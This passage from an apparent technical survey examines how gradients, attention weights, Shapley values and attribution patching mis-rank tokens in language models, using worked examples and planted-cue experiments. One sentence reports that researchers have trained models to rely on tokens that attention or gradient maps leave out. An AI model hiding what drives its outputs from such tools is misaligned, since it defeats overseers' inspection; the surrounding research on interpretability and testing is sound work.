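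A model's components can be redundant, just as the words in a prompt can. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when they disabled individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, later components partly made up for the loss. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. These experiments concern heads rather than tokens, but they show that the effect of removing one part of a model can understate what that part normally contributes.

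Something similar can happen within one attention step. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls it attention self-repair. If two tokens both have a value of 10 and share the attention equally, the output is 10. Lowering one token's comparison score moves attention to the other token, and the output is still 10. The gradient with respect to a comparison score is

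> attention weight × (value − output)

which is 0.5 × (10 − 10) = 0 for both tokens, even though they supply the whole output.

### Interaction

Consider the sentence "It is not true that he did not pay". Let a and b stand for the two occurrences of "not", and let the output be 1 if the model concludes that he failed to pay. Deleting either "not" changes the output from 0 to 1, and deleting both brings it back to 0:

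> f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab

Deletion gives each "not" a score of 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is also −1. But integrated gradients gives each "not" a score of 0, because the gradient along its path is 1 − 2t, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The Shapley value is also 0, because each "not" raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second.

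This failure is unavoidable for any complete method that treats inputs with identical roles alike. The two scores must add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0, and the two inputs play identical roles, so each must get a score of 0. Zero is a correct average of what each word contributes over the possible orders, but it is very misleading as a measure of whether the word matters in this sentence.

Each column of the table contains a zero for an input that affects the output:

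| Function and input | Gradient | Deleting one input | Integrated gradients from 0 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b − ab at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| a + b − 2ab at (1, 1) | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Deleting words in groups shows that "Jamal" and "he" are redundant with each other, but it would miss the two occurrences of "not", because the output is 0 whether both are present or both are deleted. A tester also needs to delete words one at a time.

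Even a combination of methods can miss an input that the output depends on. For a(b − c) at (1, 1, 1), all four methods assign a score of 0 to a, because b and c cancel. But a determines whether b and c affect the output. If b is deleted, the output is −1 with a and 0 without it.

### Attention sinks

Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens with values of 0 and 10. Its output is

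> 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

The first token adds nothing to this sum, so a score that multiplies weight by value gives it 0 and gives the second token 1. But if the first token is deleted, the softmax gives all the attention to the second, and the output rises from 1 to 10. Deleting the second token only lowers the output from 1 to 0. The first token has the larger effect, even though its value is 0, because it reduces the attention given to the second.

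A gradient can detect this if it includes the effect on the comparison scores. The gradient with respect to the first token's score is 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9. A gradient multiplied by the token's value alone would still give 0.

Some tokens in large language models behave somewhat like this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes how models put very high attention weights on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vectors are much shorter than other tokens'. Its key vectors are also short but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a high score. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help models avoid mixing too much information between positions.

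High attention to a sink is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that word's meaning. Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, corrects for this, but it also hides the sink's role in limiting what other tokens contribute. Some sinks do carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text in which global information in the sink shaped the output.

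The arithmetic above probably overstates the effect of deleting a sink in practice. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) removed the special beginning-of-text token and found that a sink formed on the new first token within two transformer blocks. A real model may therefore depend on having a sink without depending much on which token serves as one.

### Attention weights that the output does not determine

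*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for long enough inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output from a head. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 5 and 10. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 5, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The rest of the model therefore receives the same number whether the middle token has the smallest weight or the largest.

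Different attention weights can give a head the same output if the input is long enough. If the head's value vectors have d entries, a new set of weights must satisfy d equations to reproduce the output, plus one more to add up to 1. With n tokens, that leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. The softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, which leaves at least 447 such directions for a 512-token passage.

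Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction, effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which again give 5. Effective weights need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. In BERT, effective weights matched the ordinary ones on passages of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from them as passages grew longer. The correction removed the large weights that BERT's middle layers put on the separator token.

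The correction keeps the value vectors fixed, so it fails on the sink example. It changes the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0 and 0.1, which gives zero weight to the token whose deletion raises the output from 1 to 10.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model computes attention weights. They come from queries and keys, and the size of the key vectors affects whether the alternative weights are possible. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) nevertheless considers the problem real for relatively long inputs and proposes a different correction whose weights still add up to 1.

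The proof shows that a head could have produced the same output with a much smaller weight on a given token, so a large weight and the resulting output don't prove that the head relied on that token. The weights still aren't arbitrary, because the model computes only one set for a given prompt.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. They are also linear, in the sense that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method with both properties cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near a given input.

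They treat the problem as a test between two claims about one feature (an input variable). A loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. The applicant sees only the attribution scores and has to choose. Sensitivity is the probability of recognizing one of these behaviours when it is present, and specificity is the probability of recognizing the other. Both refer to the least favourable model that has the behaviour. The theorem is

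> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof changes the model outside the region the user is asking about. Suppose the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether changes between 1.9 and 2.1 affect the output. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at f(2) − f(0). A model that always outputs 0 scores 0. So does a model that outputs x − 2 between 1.9 and 2.1 and returns to 0 at x = 0, although every small change around 2 affects its output. A third model that outputs 5 for every x above 1 and falls to 0 at x = 0 would score 5, although small changes around 2 don't affect its output.

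The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, which complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to do.

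The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that attribution methods may work much better on models people actually train. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attribution scores to predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. None of the experiments used language models.

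Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for some families of models, the sign of a complete method's score disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of the models. This range appears to need a baseline centred on zero. One such family is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the signs disagree in about 31% of these models if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but in only about 2% if the baseline is always 0.8.

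Another reply is that the theorem tests these methods for something they were not designed to do. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the integrated gradients score of 1 correctly describes the move from the baseline of 0 to 2, even though small changes around 2 have no effect. This defence is fair, but it means users can no longer treat the scores as predictions about other changes.

Words can't be varied by small amounts as numbers can, which raises the question of whether the proof applies to text. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A deletion test allows only two values, present and missing, but the small examples are enough to show that a word can have a Shapley value of 0 either because the model ignores it or even though it is a "not" whose deletion reverses the answer.

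They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on many changed inputs, which is the basic idea of behavioural testing. This can require many runs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

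### Missed effects in real transformers

Research on the internal components of language models offers direct evidence of how often gradients miss real effects. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its activation from another prompt, and measures how the output changes. It is accurate but slow. A 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

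> estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with actual patching on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" while the researchers replaced activations with those from a prompt about Beijing. Some components with large effects had very low estimates. The researchers were especially concerned about these false negatives, because a user can easily expose a false positive by patching the few highest-ranked components.

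Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of false negatives. One was saturation in the attention softmax, which hid the effects of queries and keys. The other was cancellation, which happens when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. For two of the three worst neuron false negatives they corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect.

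Kramár and colleagues changed attribution patching to address both causes of false negatives. For queries and keys, they recalculated the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. Both changes reduced the number of false negatives. Even without them, attribution patching found important components more efficiently than the other fast methods they tried. The corrected version missed the effects of a small minority of components.

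Later work has confirmed that the errors can be large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and actual patching for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers. Replacing the gradients with the rules of relevance propagation raised the correlation to 0.956. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects, depending on the model and task. Even the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, had an error of 61% on a task that required recalling facts.

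The errors can still leave most of a ranking intact. On a task where GPT-2 must work out who receives something in a sentence, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important attention heads. But it ranked the head with the seventh-largest true effect 27th, because the gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding a curvature term calculated through the whole network moved the head up to 12th. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) similarly finds that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts for the same task.

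Zhang and Wang disagree, arguing that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds rather than from saturation at the component itself. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. However, their argument against local corrections is mainly about feed-forward neurons, and they left Kramár and colleagues' method out of their main comparison. Saturation could still be the main problem for queries and keys.

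A gradient at a word's embedding passes back through the same attention steps and later layers, so similar errors can hide an important word. But these studies measure internal components and don't show how many input tokens gradients miss. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Jacobian Scopes, removing the highest-scoring tokens damaged the prediction more than removing random ones, so gradients do find tokens that matter. The tests removed only the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, though, so they could not detect an important token that the gradient had ranked near the bottom.

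## Experiments that change attention weights

If a word with a high attention weight is responsible for a model's output, moving that weight to another word should change the output. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested attention weights in this way, and their results started a dispute over whether attention explains anything. They mostly used recurrent classifiers, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. The networks in these experiments usually read in both directions, produced a vector for each word, and combined the vectors with attention weights:

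> text vector = Σ_t α_t h_t

Here h_t is the vector at word t and α_t is its attention weight. A final layer turned the text vector into a prediction. This is an easy case for treating attention as an explanation, because the weights come immediately before the output.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when they left the word out. Their datasets included film reviews, tweets, news articles, hospital notes and reading questions. For each text they ranked the words by each measure and calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

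The average τ between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. The average τ between attention and leaving words out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient generally agreed much better with leaving words out than attention did. Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, and the agreement between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Their explanation is that a recurrent vector can contain information from every word in the text, so a weight on a word's position is not a weight on the word itself.

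Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients, which ignores any effect a word has by changing the weights. Leaving words out includes this effect, and it gave similar results. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order could lower τ, but they argue that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out. Attention could still agree with the other measures about the few most important words, which a τ for the whole text would obscure.

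Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights without changing the word vectors. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01 (clearly negative). Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For this review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the score was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69 from the originals.

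Hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words in these notes supplied most of the evidence.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The final attention layer weighted words in some models and whole sentences in others. To remove a weight, they set it to zero and scaled up the rest to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25.

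Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the predicted probabilities more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. This is modest evidence that attention weights show which items matter. But in recurrent models that weighted sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest this is because documents often repeat the evidence. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

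They therefore removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also removed items at random and in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention order often did better than random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the documents that needed fewer removals with gradient order outnumbered those that needed fewer with attention order by at least 1.6 to 1. These gradients rank positions in the attention layer, so the result doesn't show that gradients are better at finding which input words matter.

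In many models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large fraction of the items before the decision changed, even when the attention layer weighted hundreds of words. They needed far fewer removals when each vector contained information only from its near neighbours, and fewer still when the model didn't mix information between words. In the models without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Attention weights seem to be a better guide to important words when each vector represents mainly its own word, and Jain and Wallace's results with a simple layer also support this. Attention weights may therefore be less reliable in transformers, which mix information between positions at every layer.

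### Training a rival model

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights as if they were independent of the model. The component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overrode that component separately for each text, so they didn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that such alternatives are easy to find in a two-way classifier, because an average IMDb review has 179 words and many weightings of their vectors give the same score.

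They ran four tests on the same kind of recurrent classifier:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news datasets this made almost no difference to performance, so they dropped those datasets from the later tests. If a model doesn't need attention, changing its attention weights can't settle the dispute.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It was quite stable on short film reviews. On hospital notes without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less surprising.
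- **Weights as a guide.** They gave attention weights from the recurrent model to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler network.
- **A rival model.** They trained a second recurrent model to make the same predictions as the first while using attention weights as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this required one model to work for the whole dataset.

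The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
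| Word by word | from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the rival model's weights, except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention weights contain real information about which words matter. The results are convincing evidence about which words are useful for the task, but weaker evidence about which words the recurrent model used, since "waste" is a helpful clue for any model that judges film reviews.

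Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival models also support Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, they found rivals with F1 scores close to the original's and an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 to 0.514 from its attention weights. On IMDb, one rival scored 0.905, although the simple network's score fell to 0.700 when it used that rival's weights. So a recurrent model can predict well even when its attention weights are a poor guide to the informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they show that changing the weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easy it is.

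### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an explanation is. To Jain and Wallace, an explanation is a faithful account of which words are responsible for an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, under this definition, it is a problem if a model can make the same prediction with very different attention weights. They also found the correlations with other measures convincing. But they maintain that trained weights are not arbitrary, that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, and that plausible explanations can still be valuable.

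Jain and Wallace concede that a trained model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. They also concede that one prediction may have several good explanations, but they would then want the model to highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence doesn't require this, so it doesn't reassure someone checking whether "Jamal" affected the legal advice.

Some researchers responded to the dispute by trying to make attention more faithful or more plausible. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these attempts, including sparse weights and training that guides attention. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when methods already exist to measure how much each input matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift towards disabling whole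 attention heads and measuring the effect on performance. Disabling heads shows which heads matter for a task, but not which words matter in a particular prompt.

### Redistributing attention in transformers

The 2019 experiments don't transfer directly to current language models. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in one layer also changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their own weights. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a standard transformer, so blocking enough of it has to affect the output. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), for example, used multiple-choice questions about a passage and prevented the answer options from attending to the passage, while leaving all other attention links open. This lowered the average score by 26.8 points to 42.5.

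A smaller change may have no such effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help to carry context across a sentence. They raised the attention on these function tokens by adding a bonus δ to their scores before the softmax:

> weight on token j ∝ exp(q · k_j / √d + δ)

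They applied the bonus in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models. At the largest bonus, δ = 2, the average attention weight on a function token rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in Llama 3.2 1B.

GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. On Dangal and Shakya's measure of degradation, OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, though Dangal and Shakya ran each Llama model with only two random seeds. They also confirmed the change in attention only between tokens five positions apart, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

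OPT did depend on some of these function tokens. When Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions with line breaks, the probability of a later word fell, and at 16 of 21 distances it fell more than when they replaced the same number of content words. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors and not through the attention they receive. But other positions need attention to collect that information. The experiment that increased attention to these tokens shows only that the extra attention didn't help, possibly because training had already set the weights near a useful level.

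Dangal and Shakya also claim that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. They gave models four invented facts and checked whether the correct name ranked above the three others. The comparison they consider most compelling is evidence against their claim, because the model whose attention fell more also retrieved the correct name less often. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90% in the smaller Llama model, which retrieved the correct name 58.5% of the time, and by 82% in OPT, which retrieved it 84% of the time. The results within each model support their claim better. For example, OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its attention to earlier tokens fell. However, increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

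### High attention without an effect on behaviour

In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) compared attention with behaviour without altering the attention weights. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks with a broken command-line tool. After repeated failures, they inserted one of five messages, or none, and recorded whether the model gave up. In the last full-attention layer, they also measured attention from the model's 50 most recent tokens to the message.

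| Inserted message | Attention to message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Sympathetic, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Sympathetic, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| First-person sympathetic message with its words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention but had no measurable effect on whether the model gave up or how many times it tried the tool. The same words in their normal order received less attention and raised the share of abandoned tasks to 36%. Santana and Vico think the scrambled text drew attention because it was surprising.

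This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the attention figures come from a matched subset of 36 tasks and from one layer of one small model. Most of that model's layers use a different form of attention. The scrambled message could also have changed the model's wording or reasoning without making it give up. The result is still a clear counterexample to the assumption that the passage with the most attention most influences what the model does.

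*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where failure was most common, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it avoided it. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. An average can hide differences in the few heads that matter, so this result is mainly evidence against using average attention to show which tokens a model depends on.

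Attention to a token can also track the output without showing that the token caused it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how cues in a multiple-choice prompt push models towards a particular option. One of its measures is how often selected heads attend most strongly to that option's letter. The letter also appears outside the cue, in the list of options and the answer instructions, and the paper warns that the measure partly tracks the option the model is about to choose. High attention to the letter could therefore reflect the answer whether or not the cue caused it. The paper bases its causal claims on interventions instead, such as scaling attention to the cue up or down.

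### Attention as a lever and as a report

Changing attention can still be an effective way to change a model's output. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) adds a bias to attention scores to change which software tool a model selects. The bias works in both directions, and it corrected about 91% of wrong selections when the researchers aimed it at the correct tool. They had to know which tool was correct, so this isn't a way to discover what the model relied on.

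Researchers can observe attention weights to judge which tokens matter, or change the weights to see how the output responds. *Format as a Prior* (2025) does both, using prompts that contain two conflicting pieces of evidence in different formats. The piece that received more attention was not necessarily more likely to determine the answer. The observed weights did contain some information, because models with more unequal attention were less likely to recognize both sides of the conflict. Scaling the weights to give both pieces equal total attention made all three models recognize both sides more often.

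A single attention head can show how attention can be a strong lever and a bad report. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Police", which has a value of 1, and 0.1 on "Jamal", which has a value of 10. Its output is

> 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

Moving 0.4 of the weight from "Police" to "Jamal" raises the output to 5.5, so changing the weights can have a large effect. With the original weights, "Police" gets nine times as much attention as "Jamal", but replacing it affects the output much less. If replacing "Police" with "Officers" changes its value to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.09. If replacing "Jamal" with another name changes its value to −10, the output falls by 2.

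Conversely, attention weights can highlight the right word even when changing them doesn't affect the prediction. In Jain and Wallace's film review, the vector at "was" may have contained information about "waste", because a recurrent network mixes words together. Moving the attention from "waste" to "was" would then leave the prediction unchanged even if the model depended heavily on "waste".

For the same reason, neither shuffling the weights nor Dangal and Shakya's null results can show that attention highlights the wrong words. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with the effect of leaving words out is more relevant because it changes the input, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept its results. But if two words are redundant, such as "Jamal" and "he", deleting one may barely change the output, and a correct attention weight on either would then look like a mistake.

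## Tests with cues whose importance is known in advance

When two methods disagree about a word's importance, we can't tell which is wrong without knowing which words the model used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a film review and a BERT sentiment classifier. The gradient norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the review, input times gradient gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

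Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a cue. They insert a word or passage that determines the right answer, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the method ranks it first. Suppose a developer adds the invented word "zorple" to some of the legal prompts in a model's training data and makes "No" the correct answer to all of those prompts. If the trained model answers "No" to new prompts that contain "zorple", and a model trained without the word does no better than guessing on them, the first model must be relying on "zorple". A method that gives the word a low score has missed a token the model depends on.

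### Shortcuts planted in training data

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in film reviews of about 20 tokens, others about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The cues were tokens that appeared nowhere else in the data. In the simplest version, token A meant one label and token B meant the other. In the second, A and B determined the label only if a third token, C, was also in the text. In the third, A and B both appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

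Bastings and colleagues trained a BERT model and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on each version. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained the cue. Models trained without the cues scored 50% on the same texts, so the trained models could not have got the answers from anything else in the texts. This check is weaker for token C, which appears in every test text of its version, so a model that ignored it would score just as well. To discourage models from ignoring it, they put single tokens from the two-token cues into ordinary training examples without changing the labels.

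They then let each method highlight as many tokens as the cue contained, and measured the share of highlighted tokens that belonged to the cue. Because the highlight and the cue have the same number of tokens, this share is both the precision and the coverage. A random ranking scored at most 0.10. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest score across the three datasets.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
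|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
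| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME, the only method here that doesn't use gradients, masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The table's LIME results use 3,000 masked versions of each text.

For BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the cue tokens, although it is the simplest method in the table. In the long film reviews where the cue was an ordered pair, a user would have to read the top 2 tokens of its ranking, on average, to find the whole cue, compared with the top 189 for input times gradient.

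This success depends on measuring the length of each gradient vector. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the vector's entries instead, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average. A vector with entries of 0.3 and −0.3 has an average of 0 but a length of 0.42. Another group had used such averages and found a single planted token only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging.

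Integrated gradients was just as sensitive to its settings. With a baseline of zero, it did no better on BERT than input times gradient, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 didn't help, possibly because BERT rescales its embeddings before using them, so shrinking them all by the same factor changes little until they are almost zero. Using a mask token as the baseline mostly helped. Explaining the probability of the label instead of the raw score then lowered the precision for single tokens in short reviews from 0.71 to 0.48.

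The ranking of methods also reversed between the two networks. In the LSTM, input times gradient found every single-token cue, while the gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in two-token cues. The LSTM probably used both tokens, at least in the Wikipedia comments, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 95% of them there. So the gradient norm seems to have missed tokens the LSTM depended on, and a method that works well on one kind of model may not work well on another.

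All of these figures come from a single training run per model. The cues were also unusually easy to detect because they predicted the label perfectly and had no other use, whereas a name like "Jamal" might shift a model's advice only slightly. Training also did not reward the models for hiding which tokens they used, but researchers have trained other models to rely on tokens that the models' attention or gradient maps leave out.

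### A password in irrelevant text

Larger language models can use a planted cue without any training, because they can look up a fact in the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a password in a long text about unrelated matters, such as a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The prompt opened with general instructions and ended by asking for the password to the "zone of Hagazin". One sentence in the middle gave it as "Yin". After confirming that the model answered correctly, they scored every token for its importance to "Yin" and calculated

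> hit ratio = total score of the instructions, the password sentence and the question ÷ total score of all tokens

They varied the length of the irrelevant text and the position of the password. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B. Its last two columns compare the average score of a relevant token with that of a distractor (a token in the irrelevant text). The values in these columns can be calculated from the hit ratios, given that about 75 tokens were relevant at each length.

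| Method | 1K tokens | 2K | 3K | 4K | Relevant ÷ distractor, 1K | Relevant ÷ distractor, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50% | 3.75% | 2.50% | 1.88% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49% | 8.21% | 4.44% | 2.28% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input × gradient | 12.20% | 4.44% | 3.49% | 1.68% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.57% | 10.83% | 7.29% | 3.37% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73% | 14.82% | 9.91% | 5.24% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
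| AtMan | 19.94% | 16.69% | 12.67% | 4.34% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 18.27% | 12.28% | 6.62% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Attention bias optimization | 41.75% | 31.72% | 25.54% | 18.83% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

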